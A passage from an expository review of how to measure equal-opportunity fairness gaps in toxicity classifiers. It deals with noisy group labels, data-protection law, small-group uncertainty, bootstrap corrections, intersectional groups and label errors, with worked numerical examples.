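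They therefore derive a more general correction that does not need the assumption. It also uses the rate of wrong group labels among the positive cases that the model gets right, which for a toxicity classifier are the toxic comments it flags. To find these rates with fewer checks, they check the cases where the guessed group is most uncertain. On the income data, this required far fewer correct labels than checking cases at random. Choosing cases this way would not work with a plain keyword list, because the list gives no probabilities and all 440 comments without a name look equally certain.

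Evaluators can also save work by checking only toxic comments, because measuring equal opportunity requires group labels only for the positive class (Ethayarajh, 2020, *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*). In Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia test set, they would label about 3,060 comments instead of 31,866. Labelling a random sample of those would take even less work, but the result would be less certain.

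### Making a classifier fairer with wrong group labels

Developers also use group labels to reduce a gap between groups, and wrong labels can undermine this. Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method randomly changes some of a trained classifier's decisions, with different probabilities for each group. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) examine what happens if the labels used to choose those probabilities are partly wrong.

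"Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information" (Awasthi et al., 2020) proves that postprocessing with imperfect group labels will not widen the TPR gap or the FPR gap if two conditions hold. First, errors in the group labels must be independent of the original classifier's decisions, given the true group and the true class. Second, the two groups' mislabelling rates must add up to no more than 100%, separately for positive and negative cases. Mislabelling 30% of one group and 60% of the other, for example, would meet the second condition.

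This is because the shrinkage from random errors, described above, makes the original classifier look fairer than it is, so the method corrects it too little. If half the labels are wrong at random, the groups look identical and the method normally changes nothing. But if either condition fails, the corrected classifier can be less fair than the original, and even a moderate link between label errors and decisions can be enough to cause this. Developers who rely on keyword lists therefore can't count on this guarantee. The proof also assumes that each new case's true group is known when the classifier makes its decision, which is rarely possible for online comments.

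Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, build protection against wrong group labels into training. They measure fairness with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. They calculate it for positive cases from each group against negative cases from each group, and try to keep every result close to the overall AUC. The model has to meet this condition for the labelled groups and for every other composition of the groups within a set distance. If that distance is large enough to include the true groups, the model also meets the condition for them.

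Wu and colleagues tested the method on three tables of personal and financial data and four collections of real and fake face images, but not on text. In the tables, they randomly flipped 10% to 50% of the group labels. They measured the fairness violation as the largest difference between any group result and the overall AUC, and the method had the smallest violation every time. On the income data with half the labels flipped, its violation was 0.032, compared with about 0.037 for two existing fairness methods and 0.077 for a model with no fairness condition.

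That result is odd, because randomly flipping half the labels between two groups leaves no information about the true groups. All three fairness methods still cut the violation by at least half, so much of the improvement probably comes from something other than the group labels. Random flipping is also the easier kind of error to handle, and labels from a keyword list would be a more relevant test for a toxicity classifier. Even then, a small violation by this measure would not guarantee a small TPR gap at a website's threshold.

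### Why group labels are missing

Almost all of this work exists because evaluators lack the demographic labels they need. One obstacle, Ethayarajh notes, is that most language datasets come without these labels and adding them by hand is slow and expensive.

People may also refuse to state their race to protect their privacy, or deliberately give a false answer. Kallus and colleagues note that patients may refuse because they fear discrimination. Asking everyone therefore produces both missing and wrong labels, and the people who decline may differ from those who answer.

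The law also restricts collection. US lenders generally may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, although some may ask for it voluntarily to check compliance. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal traits such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 9 does not list gender or age. Ramineni and colleagues report that, because of such rules, most companies' internal datasets contain no protected traits.

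Article 9 of the GDPR also covers guessed traits, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that it applies to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The rule affects author labels most, because marking a comment's author as Muslim reveals the religion of an identifiable person, which marking the comment as an attack on Muslims in general doesn't do.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act creates an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. However, the Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring and credit, not ordinary comment moderation, so the exception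 as originally written did not cover most toxicity classifiers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments. Lawmakers later negotiated the final text, so the proposal's wording is not a reliable guide for a company with an ordinary toxicity classifier. The amendment to the AI Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties include examining data for bias that is likely to lead to illegal discrimination, but Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that the rules do not define at all how to do this in practice.

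### Is it harmful to guess people's identity?

Guessing someone's race or gender can be unethical even where it is legal. Awasthi and colleagues raise this objection to their own method in the 2021 paper. Every method makes mistakes, and assigning someone the wrong gender can hurt them considerably. A company that builds a model to guess identities for an internal check may also later use it for something else, such as advertising.

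They reply that early evidence of bias can help secure the money and staff for a more careful evaluation. Without any estimate, a company can say it knows of no problem.

The reply is convincing only if the early evidence correctly identifies which group the classifier disadvantages. In the keyword example, the estimate suggested that the classifier favoured group B, which would have been a reason not to investigate the abuse that the classifier missed. The case for guessing labels is much stronger when the evaluator also checks some flagged and some missed toxic comments by hand. The objection is also weaker for labels that describe whom a comment attacks, because these require no guess about a particular person. For author labels, an evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing only group totals and deleting the individual guesses, but those authors have still not agreed to the guessing.

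## Small groups and statistical uncertainty

An equal opportunity difference is an estimate, because it comes from a sample of texts. Another sample from the same website would give a different number, and the fewer toxic texts a group has, the more the number can change. More harmless texts from the group don't make the estimate more precise, because the TPR is calculated only from toxic texts.

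A large dataset can therefore contain few toxic comments that mention a given group. Ashktorab and colleagues found that 247,581 of the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments contained at least one of 50 identity terms, but only 29,509 of these (11.9%) counted as toxic. A test set usually contains only a fraction of those toxic comments, spread across all 50 terms.

With two groups, two true labels and two decisions, there are eight proportions to estimate. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that samples can determine these proportions very accurately when groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", but in toxicity data both are usually unbalanced.

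### How uncertain a single gap is

The standard error of a TPR is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For a group with n toxic texts, it is

√(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n)

In the three-group example, the classifier caught 28 of the 40 toxic comments about group B, a TPR of 0.70. One more correct decision would have raised the rate by 0.025. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40), or 0.072. For group A, with 200 toxic comments and a TPR of 0.80, it is 0.028. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

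√(0.072² + 0.028²) = 0.078

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the gap of 0.10 runs from about −0.05 to 0.25. The classifier might miss abuse against both groups at the same rate, or it might miss far more of the abuse against B.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group B. Even an unlimited supply of comments about A would only narrow the interval to between −0.04 and 0.24. With about 120 toxic comments about B, the interval around an observed gap of 0.10 would just exclude zero. But observed gaps vary from sample to sample, so an evaluator would detect a true gap of 0.10 only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 440 toxic comments about B, or roughly 4,400 comments about B if 10% are toxic.

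These formulas assume that the comments are independent. If a few people wrote most of a group's toxic comments, as may have happened with the 86 authors in Huang and colleagues' Polish data, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Why the largest gap is too large

Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 0.80 for each of ten groups, and each group has 40 toxic comments. The true largest gap is zero, but the observed TPRs vary by chance with a standard error of 0.063, so the gap between the highest and lowest will average about 0.19. The table gives the expected largest gap for other numbers of groups, again with a true gap of zero.

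| Groups | 40 toxic comments each | 400 toxic comments each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The first row also applies to the absolute DEO, which can't be negative, so any chance difference between groups counts as a gap. In the signed DEO, chance differences in opposite directions cancel out on average.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures that summarize differences between many groups in one number, including the largest gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. All six came out too high in simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups.

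For some of the measures, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least as large as the function of the average. The absolute value is convex. A group's observed difference from the mean can be positive in one sample and negative in the next, and taking absolute values stops the two from cancelling. The largest gap between groups is also too large on average. The highest observed rate is never below the observed rate of the group with the highest true rate, so on average it is at least as high as that true rate. The lowest observed rate is too low on average for the same reason.

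Small groups can mislead evaluators who compare different traits. A classifier may seem less fair by religion than by gender only because the test set has more religions, each with fewer comments. A developer might then retrain the classifier to close a gap that doesn't exist, and make it less accurate for everyone.

### Removing the part due to chance

Lum and colleagues propose measuring the spread between groups by its variance, because the effect of chance on the variance is known exactly. With K groups, the expected variance of the observed rates is

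true variance + (1/K) Σ σ(k)²

where σ(k) is the standard error of group k's rate. An evaluator can estimate the standard errors and subtract their average square. In the ten-group example, chance alone gives a variance of 0.004 (0.063 squared), and subtracting 0.004 leaves the correct answer, zero. The correction dates from 1954, and researchers have long used it to combine the results of separate studies.

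The corrected variance still needs an interval, which evaluators usually get with the bootstrap. They draw as many texts from each group as it contains, with replacement, so some texts can appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the corrected variance, repeat both steps many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The ordinary bootstrap fails here because it adds chance variation a second time. The original sample already scatters the groups' rates, and every new draw scatters them further around those wrong values. If μ is a group's true rate and n its number of texts, the variance of a resampled rate is

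2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is nearly twice the original. In the ten-group example it is 0.0079, so subtracting 0.004 leaves a spread that doesn't exist. The effect on the largest gap is just as bad. Its resampled values would average about 0.27, although the true gap is zero.

The double-corrected estimator subtracts the larger amount, which it calculates from each resample. Lum and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 5,000 texts in 100 groups. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance. In the rows with unequal performance, the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

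| Group sizes | True performance | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They also trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year in the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The test set has about 14,650 people, but only 0.9% belong to the smallest racial group and 0.1% (about 15 people) to the oldest of eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals showed a clear difference in TPR between races and between ages, but both intervals included zero after the double correction.

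This doesn't prove that the model treats the groups equally, because a large difference could go undetected with so few people. The variance also doesn't show which group is worse off, and few readers can tell whether a given value is large. An evaluator can make it easier to interpret by taking the square root. In the simulation's unequal cases, the true variance is 0.055, so a group's rate is typically 0.23 away from the mean.

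### Intervals that hold for any sample size

The 1.96 in the ordinary interval comes from a normal approximation that is poor in small groups. Ethayarajh instead uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value at any sample size.

The first step is to express equal opportunity as a difference in loss. A toxic text has a loss of 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if the classifier flags it, and harmless texts are left out. A group's average loss is then its FNR, and the difference between two groups' averages is the size of the DEO. Dividing a text's loss by its group's share of the toxic texts, with a plus sign for one group and a minus sign for the other, gives a crude estimate of the gap from that text alone. The average of these values is the estimated gap.

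Let n be the number of texts, σ² the variance of the single-text values, C the highest possible cost and γ the smaller group's share. The probability that the estimated gap is wrong by more than t is at most

2 exp(−n t² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)))

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives a 95% interval. For groups A and B, t is about 0.28, so the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38, almost twice as wide as the ordinary one.

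Ethayarajh tested the method on a language dataset with ten genres, treating the genres as groups and the rate of disagreement among human annotators as the cost. With as few as 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true value 100% of the time, so they were reliable but wider than they needed to be.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples needed to support a claim of bias. Ethayarajh considers a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. If the two groups are the same size and the variance is at its maximum, establishing this gap with 95% confidence takes 11,903 examples. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose, has 3,160 examples, which is enough to establish only gaps of 9.75 points or more.

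The same number applies to a 5-point DEO, but all 11,903 texts must be toxic. If the smaller group has only 10% of the toxic texts, the same assumptions require about 296,000.

These figures are very pessimistic, because the variance reaches its maximum only if the classifier misses every toxic text. With TPRs of 0.80 and 0.75 in groups of equal size, the formula requires about 2,750 toxic texts, compared with about 1,070 under the ordinary approximation. The requirement also depends on whether the evaluator counts missed or flagged texts. Ethayarajh calls the two equivalent, and both give a gap of the same size, but flagged texts are more common in this example. Counting them more than triples the variance and raises the requirement to about 9,240. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore count the rarer outcome.

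### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

Many evaluators call a classifier unfair if the gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.1. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that this applies the same limit to a group of 10 as to a group of 10,000. They instead check whether chance could plausibly explain the gap, using one of two statistical tests depending on the amount of data.

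They developed the tests mainly for demographic parity, which compares the share of favourable decisions in a group with the share in its background set. The tests use four counts, the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If every count is at least 30, they use the Wald test, which divides the gap between the two shares by its standard error. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian test. It starts from a flat prior, which treats all combinations of the four underlying proportions as equally likely, and updates it with the counts. The evaluator then draws thousands of sets of proportions from the updated distribution, calculates the gap for each and checks whether the middle 95% of these gaps includes zero.

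Extending this to equal opportunity only requires changing the counts to the numbers of flagged and missed toxic texts inside and outside the group. In the example, group B has 28 flagged and 12 missed, and group A, the comparison, has 160 and 40. Because 12 is below the minimum, the Bayesian test applies. It gives an interval of about −0.04 to 0.26, close to the ordinary one.

The two tests disagree much more in tiny groups. Suppose a group has five toxic comments and the classifier catches them all. The standard error formula gives zero, as if the TPR were certain to be 1.00, and the Wald test indicates that the classifier protects this group better than group A. Yet a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 would catch all five about a third of the time. The Bayesian interval for the gap runs from about −0.26 to 0.22, which includes zero.

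Ferrara and colleagues give a real example from the Adult data, a group of two people. The Wald interval for the gap in favourable decisions was −0.204 to −0.192, while the Bayesian interval was −0.190 to 0.488. The bootstrap, which Fairlearn also offers, gave the same interval as the Wald method because resampling two identical outcomes produces no variation.

The Bayesian interval isn't ideal here either. It excludes the observed gap of about −0.198 because a flat prior pulls the estimate of the group's rate towards one half. For very small groups, the interval depends largely on the choice of prior, and Ferrara and colleagues show that priors based on the training data give quite different intervals.

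The minimum of 30 is a rule of thumb, but it seems safe. Over 20 random splits of the Adult data, the number of violations fell from 1,159 with a minimum of 1 to 1,097 with a minimum of 20, then stayed almost constant as the minimum rose to 1,000. Most of the extra violations at low minimums are probably false alarms from the Wald test.

The framework also shows when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions, before the test can find that the model disadvantages it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls this the resolution limit of fairness. For TPRs, the limit depends on the direction of the gap. If the background TPR is 0.80, a group needs about 16 toxic comments, all caught, to count as better protected.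 But it needs only two, both missed, to count as worse protected, and chance alone would produce that result in one of every 25 groups with two toxic comments.

False alarms become likely when an evaluator tests many groups. At the usual 5% significance level, 40 tests of a perfectly fair classifier will produce about two significant gaps on average, so the evaluator needs a stricter level for each test. In very large groups, even a gap too small to matter can be highly significant. A test also can't show that a gap is zero. A confidence interval is therefore more useful than the test result, because it shows how large the gap could be.

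### Intersectional groups

A classifier can work well for comments about women and for comments about Black people but badly for comments about Black women. Researchers call such combinations intersectional groups, and they quickly become small as attributes are added. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a test set of 5,000 hospital patients. The set includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race, nearly half have fewer than 25 patients.

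Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups for a European audit that combines three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. Even if the 29,509 toxic comments with identity terms in Civil Comments were spread evenly across those groups, each would have about 11.

Some researchers deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that small groups with unreliable rates count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues think this is unjust, because it lowers the standard for the people whom fairness measures should protect. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a classifier can pass even if it is wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and right about everyone else.

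The weighting also discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for a group and 85% of the time overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007, which passes. If the company collects more data from the group and its share rises to 2%, the weighted gap is 0.014, which fails, although the model is no worse.

Ratios between groups are also a problem, because they have no finite value when the group in the denominator has a TPR of zero. This can happen when a group has only three toxic comments and the classifier misses all of them. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both problems on questions whose context didn't give enough information to answer them. The models mostly replied "unknown", so favourable outcomes were rare. The size-weighted measure was close to zero for every model, and the ratio measure was often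 infinite.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether the classifier works well enough for every group, rather than equally well. For each group, they calculate an interval of 1.64 standard errors on either side of a rate such as the TPR. The optimist's measure is the lowest upper limit among the groups, and the pessimist's measure is the lowest lower limit.

| Group | Toxic comments | TPR | Lower limit | Upper limit |
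|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| B | 40 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| No group named | 400 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

An evaluator who assumes that the classifier is fair until the data show otherwise can report that it may catch up to 82% of the abuse against every group. An evaluator who requires proof can report only 58%. Both figures come from group B. Collecting more comments about B would probably raise the lower figure, so a company that has to report that figure has a reason to collect them. A company that reports the higher figure may get a better result by not collecting more.

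Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this on standard fairness datasets, and both measures tended to rise as they added data. But they also trained the models on the added data, so part of the increase probably came from better models. The measures also leave out much of what the DEO is meant to measure. A classifier with TPRs of 0.99 and 0.82 would score well on both, despite a 17-point gap.

### Dropping, pooling and borrowing

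The simplest way to handle a small group is to leave it out. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) excludes groups with fewer than 50 comments. For a DEO, the cut-off should apply to the number of toxic comments, because a group can have hundreds of comments but very few toxic ones. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) comes closer by requiring 100 examples for each combination of identity and label. Even so, at a TPR of 0.80, 100 toxic comments give a standard error of 0.04, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap between two such groups extends about 11 points either way.

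Dropping small groups makes the remaining results more reliable, but readers may assume that a missing group has no problems. Herlihy and colleagues warn that harm to such groups then goes unnoticed and unaddressed. Publishing the group's counts and its interval, even if it is very wide, avoids this with no extra work.

Pooling combines small groups into a larger one. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that includes Civil Comments, has one category for "other religions" and one for LGBTQ people. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) puts a comment in a broad group if raters marked any identity in that group. Pooling works well if the classifier performs similarly on the narrower groups, but it can hide a large difference if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier catches 10 of 20 toxic comments about one religion and 54 of 60 about another. The pooled TPR is 64 out of 80, or 0.80, the same as group A's, even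 though the classifier misses half of the toxic comments about the first religion.

A more sophisticated approach keeps the groups separate but borrows information from the others. One such method, empirical Bayes, moves each group's rate towards the average, and moves it further when the group's own data are weak:

Adjusted TPR = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed TPR − average)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups, and σ² is the squared standard error of the group's own rate. Suppose the average is 0.80 and true rates typically differ from it by 0.05. Group B's observed rate of 0.70, based on 40 comments, rises to 0.77. With 400 comments, it would rise only to 0.72.

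Herlihy and colleagues use a regression instead. It would model the rate for Black women as a baseline plus an effect for Black people, an effect for women and an extra effect for the combination. A penalty keeps each effect at zero unless the data support it. The regression can also include other explanations for a gap, such as poor audio quality in a test of speech recognition.

They tested several methods on samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, treating the full data as the truth. Empirical Bayes and the regression were far more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression also gave intervals up to 20% narrower that still contained the truth about as often as they should. *Model-based metrics* (2021) describes another way to borrow information across groups, by modeling the classifier's scores and calculating each group's rates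 from the model. In the same test, this method's intervals were too narrow and missed the truth too often.

Even with the regression, Herlihy and colleagues could not detect differences between groups in FNRs, the rates that matter for equal opportunity, though they found clear differences in accuracy and false positive rates. They conclude that the samples were too small, not that the FNRs were equal.

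In fairness work, borrowing can also hide a classifier's poor treatment of a small group. It lowers the average error across all groups by assuming that unusual rates are partly due to chance, so it pulls a group's rate toward the others even when the classifier really does treat that group badly. If B's true TPR is 0.70, the adjustment to 0.77 hides most of the problem. Adjusted rates are good for judging how a classifier treats groups in general, but anyone investigating a particular group should also look at its raw counts.

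Collecting more data is the only response that adds information about the group itself, but it can take a lot of work. The part of Civil Comments that raters checked for identities has about 530 toxic comments mentioning transgender people. A test set with a tenth of those comments would leave the group's TPR uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Using an existing classifier to search for more toxic comments raises the measured TPR, because the search mostly finds the kind that classifiers catch.

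Unlabelled comments are much easier to find than labelled ones. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) uses a small labelled set to learn how a classifier's scores relate to the true labels in each group, then estimates the error rates from the scores of many unlabelled examples. This made the fairness estimates more accurate on several standard datasets. For a group with only a handful of labelled toxic comments, however, the estimated relationship between scores and labels is uncertain and relies heavily on data from the other groups.

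### Choosing among classifiers as labels arrive

Running dozens of classifiers on the same labelled comments to choose one for a website takes a lot of computing power. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that instead sends each new comment to a single model and uses the results to learn which one to keep.

Their method, Thompson sampling, maintains a range of plausible values for each model's accuracy and for the share of texts it flags in each group. For every new comment, it draws one value at random from each range and gives each model the score

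accuracy − λ × gap − cost

where the gap is the difference between the groups in the share flagged, and λ sets how much the gap matters. The model with the highest score judges the comment, and its ranges are updated with the result. Models with little data have wide ranges, so they sometimes draw a high score and get another chance. Models that keep doing badly are soon ignored.

In one test, Kher and colleagues used 56 language models and drew streams of 50,000 comments, with repeats, from 2,000 Civil Comments passages, with race as the group. When only accuracy counted, Thompson sampling was on average 1.9 percentage points worse per comment than always using the best model, compared with 16.7 points for using the models in turn. When only the gap counted, the shortfalls were 0.5 and 12.9 points. Thompson sampling beat the other methods at every value of λ on this dataset. Across all their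 datasets, it did less well when streams had 10,000 or fewer items or when labels arrived after long delays.

These tests measure the gap in demographic parity, but Kher and colleagues explain how to use equal opportunity instead. The method would keep a separate range for each combination of model, group and true label, and could update a range only after receiving the true label. It would also learn much more slowly, because only toxic comments provide information about the TPR.

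Learning the gap is even slower when one group is rare. In the paper's mathematical guarantee, the main term for learning the gap is proportional to one over the square root of the smallest group's share, so it is about seven times as large when that group has 1% of the comments as when it has 50%. The toxicity test used two groups of equal size, which is the easiest case.

The 2,000 passages are also a small sample. With 1,000 passages per group, the measured gap for a model that flags about half of them could easily be off by 4 percentage points in either direction. Picking the smallest of 56 such gaps favours models whose measured gaps were small partly by chance, so the chosen model's gap will probably be larger on new comments.

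## Errors and disagreement in the toxicity labels

An equal opportunity difference can be wrong even with correct group labels and thousands of texts per group, because the toxicity labels come from people, who sometimes make mistakes. If raters wrongly label harmless comments as toxic more often for one group than for another, the difference can show a false gap or hide a real one. A larger sample doesn't help, because it contains the same share of mistakes.

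Labelling errors can be common. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit that found errors in 30% of 1,000 random samples from a Google collection of texts labelled for emotion.

### How wrong labels change the TPR

Evaluators calculate the TPR from the comments that raters labelled toxic, and some of those are really harmless. Let r be the share of a group's toxic labels that are right. Assume for now that the raters' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, so that the classifier flags toxic comments at one rate and harmless comments at another, whatever the raters called them. Then

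Observed TPR = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 for both group A and group B. Raters labelled 200 comments about each group as toxic, and 95% of those labels are right for A but 80% for B. For A, the classifier flags 152 of the 190 toxic comments and 1 of the 10 harmless ones, so the observed TPR is 153/200, or 0.765. For B, it flags 128 of the 160 toxic comments and 4 of the 40 harmless ones, so the observed TPR is 132/200, or 0.66. The evaluator sees a gap of 10.5 points, although the classifier's true TPR and FPR are the same for both groups.

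The table adds three cases in which the classifier actually misses more abuse against B. The FPR is 0.10 throughout, and each gap is the value for B minus the value for A.

| True TPR (A, B) | Toxic labels that are right (A, B) | Observed TPR (A, B) | True gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.80 | 95%, 80% | 0.765, 0.66 | 0 | −0.105 |
| 0.80, 0.70 | 80%, 95% | 0.66, 0.67 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
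| 0.80, 0.70 | 95%, 80% | 0.765, 0.58 | −0.10 | −0.185 |
| 0.80, 0.70 | 80%, 80% | 0.66, 0.58 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

In the second row, a real gap of 10 points almost disappears because the group that the classifier serves better has the worse labels. In the third row, the gap nearly doubles. When the labels are equally bad for both groups, as in the last row, the gap only shrinks.

When the true rates are equal, the size of the false gap is the difference in r multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so better classifiers produce larger false gaps. A perfect classifier would flag only the truly toxic comments, so its observed TPRs would be 0.95 and 0.80.

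### Equally careful raters can still create a gap

r depends on how much toxic text there is as well as on how careful the raters are, so label errors can distort the DEO even when raters are equally careful with every group.

Suppose raters recognise 90% of toxic comments and wrongly label 2% of harmless ones toxic, for both groups. Of 1,000 comments about A, half are toxic, so raters apply 450 correct toxic labels and 10 wrong ones. Of 1,000 comments about B, 10% are toxic, so they apply 90 correct toxic labels and 18 wrong ones. About 98% of the toxic labels are correct for A, but only 83% for B. With the same classifier as before, the observed TPRs are 0.78 for A and 0.68 for B, a gap of 10 points, even though the classifier and the raters' error rates are the same for both groups. Base rates can differ this much in real data, as they do for the Wikipedia comments containing the word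 "gay".

The 10% of toxic comments that the raters overlooked drop out of the TPR calculation. If the raters overlooked them at random, the TPR of the remaining comments stays the same.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) proves a similar result for companies that accept or reject applicants. In its model, an earlier decision-maker wrongly recorded some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. If a company uses these records to choose cut-offs that give equal TPRs, the TPRs are still equal when measured against applicants' true qualifications. Cut-offs chosen for equal FPRs or equalized odds no longer meet those criteria when measured the same way.

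The proof assumes that label errors are equally likely at every score, which is doubtful for toxicity because raters and classifiers both tend to miss subtle abuse. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 toxic comments, and the raters overlook 10 of the 20 it misses, its observed TPR is 80/90, or 0.89, while its true TPR is 0.80.

### Training for fairness on wrong labels

A false gap does more harm if developers train a classifier to close it. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) consider two groups that are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has a fixed share flipped at random. They prove that training for equal measured TPRs then leads to a useless classifier whose TPR equals its FPR.

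This follows from the formula above. A classifier that treats the groups alike has the same true rates for both, so the measured gap is (1 − r) × (TPR − FPR), where r is the value for the group with the flipped labels. Such a classifier can bring the gap to zero only by flagging harmless cases as often as positive ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried this on income data, flipping 30% of the women's labels and none of the men's. Training for equal TPRs brought the TPR gap below 2 percentage points. But the FPR rose from 53% to 78% for women and from 47% to 84% for men. Accuracy for men, whose labels were all correct, fell from 80% to 73%.

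Label errors can also make an unfair classifier look fair. In one constructed example, a quarter of one group's labels are wrong, and the classifier's measured true positive rate is 50% for both groups. Its actual rate is 67% for the group with the wrong labels and 50% for the other.

Their general theorem covers a classifier that satisfies equalized odds on the wrong labels:

True TPR gap = |observed TPR − observed FPR| × |difference between the groups in the share of positive cases that raters missed|

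If a classifier has an observed TPR of 0.80 and an observed FPR of 0.10 for both groups, but raters missed 5% of the abuse against one group and 20% against the other, the true TPR gap would be 0.105. This gap is the same size as the one in the first example, but it comes entirely from the opposite kind of error, overlooked abuse, which had no effect there.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions. The earlier formula is based on the assumption that the classifier's output depends on whether a comment is really toxic, and not on the raters' errors. Wang and colleagues assume that the output depends only on the raters' label, because the classifier was trained on such labels.

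Their assumption is hard to reconcile with their own description of the errors, which says raters flip labels at random, whatever the text. A classifier judging a new comment sees only the text, so it can't tell whether the raters mislabelled it, and the earlier formula should apply. The theorem is a better fit for a classifier that has memorised its training labels than for one judging new comments. The same problem affects their finding that groups are safe when their labels have equal error rates, since the example with different base rates contradicts that finding. Their broader warning holds under either assumption, because equal measured rates don't guarantee equal true rates when label quality differs between groups.

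They also propose two training methods that correct both the accuracy target and the fairness condition for wrong labels. Developers first have to estimate how often the labels are wrong in each group.

### How many wrong labels would change the result?

An evaluator who doesn't know how the label errors arose can still calculate how much they could change the result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Evaluators of COMPAS know who was arrested again but not who committed another crime, so some people who reoffended are labelled as non-reoffenders.

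Fogliato and colleagues make two assumptions, which they call implausible but convenient. The first is that errors occur in only one direction, so there are hidden offenders but no false arrests. The second is that one group has no errors. With these assumptions, they don't have to assume anything about who the hidden offenders are.

In toxicity data, hidden offenders correspond to abuse that raters overlooked. Let c be the share of a group's comments that raters labelled toxic and the classifier caught, m the share that raters labelled toxic and the classifier missed, and α the share that is toxic but overlooked by raters. Then the true FNR lies in this range:

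m / (m + c + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (m + α) / (m + c + α)

Suppose raters labelled 100 of one group's comments toxic, and the classifier caught 80 of them. If the raters overlooked another 20 toxic comments, the group's actual true positive rate (TPR) is between 80/120 (0.67), if the classifier caught none of those 20, and 100/120 (0.83), if it caught them all. If another group has correct labels and a TPR of 0.80, the evaluator can't tell which group has the lower TPR.

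Fogliato and colleagues considered a scenario for COMPAS in which white defendants reoffend as often as Black defendants, which requires 12% of white defendants to have reoffended without being recorded. Under most assumptions about which defendants these were, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the measured gaps. This counts against the defence that the tool's unequal error rates merely reflect unequal rates of reoffending. The true FNR for white defendants would be lower than the measured one only if the tool flagged unrecorded offenders more often than recorded ones, which they think unlikely. It seems just as unlikely that toxicity classifiers are better at catching abuse that raters missed than abuse they labelled.

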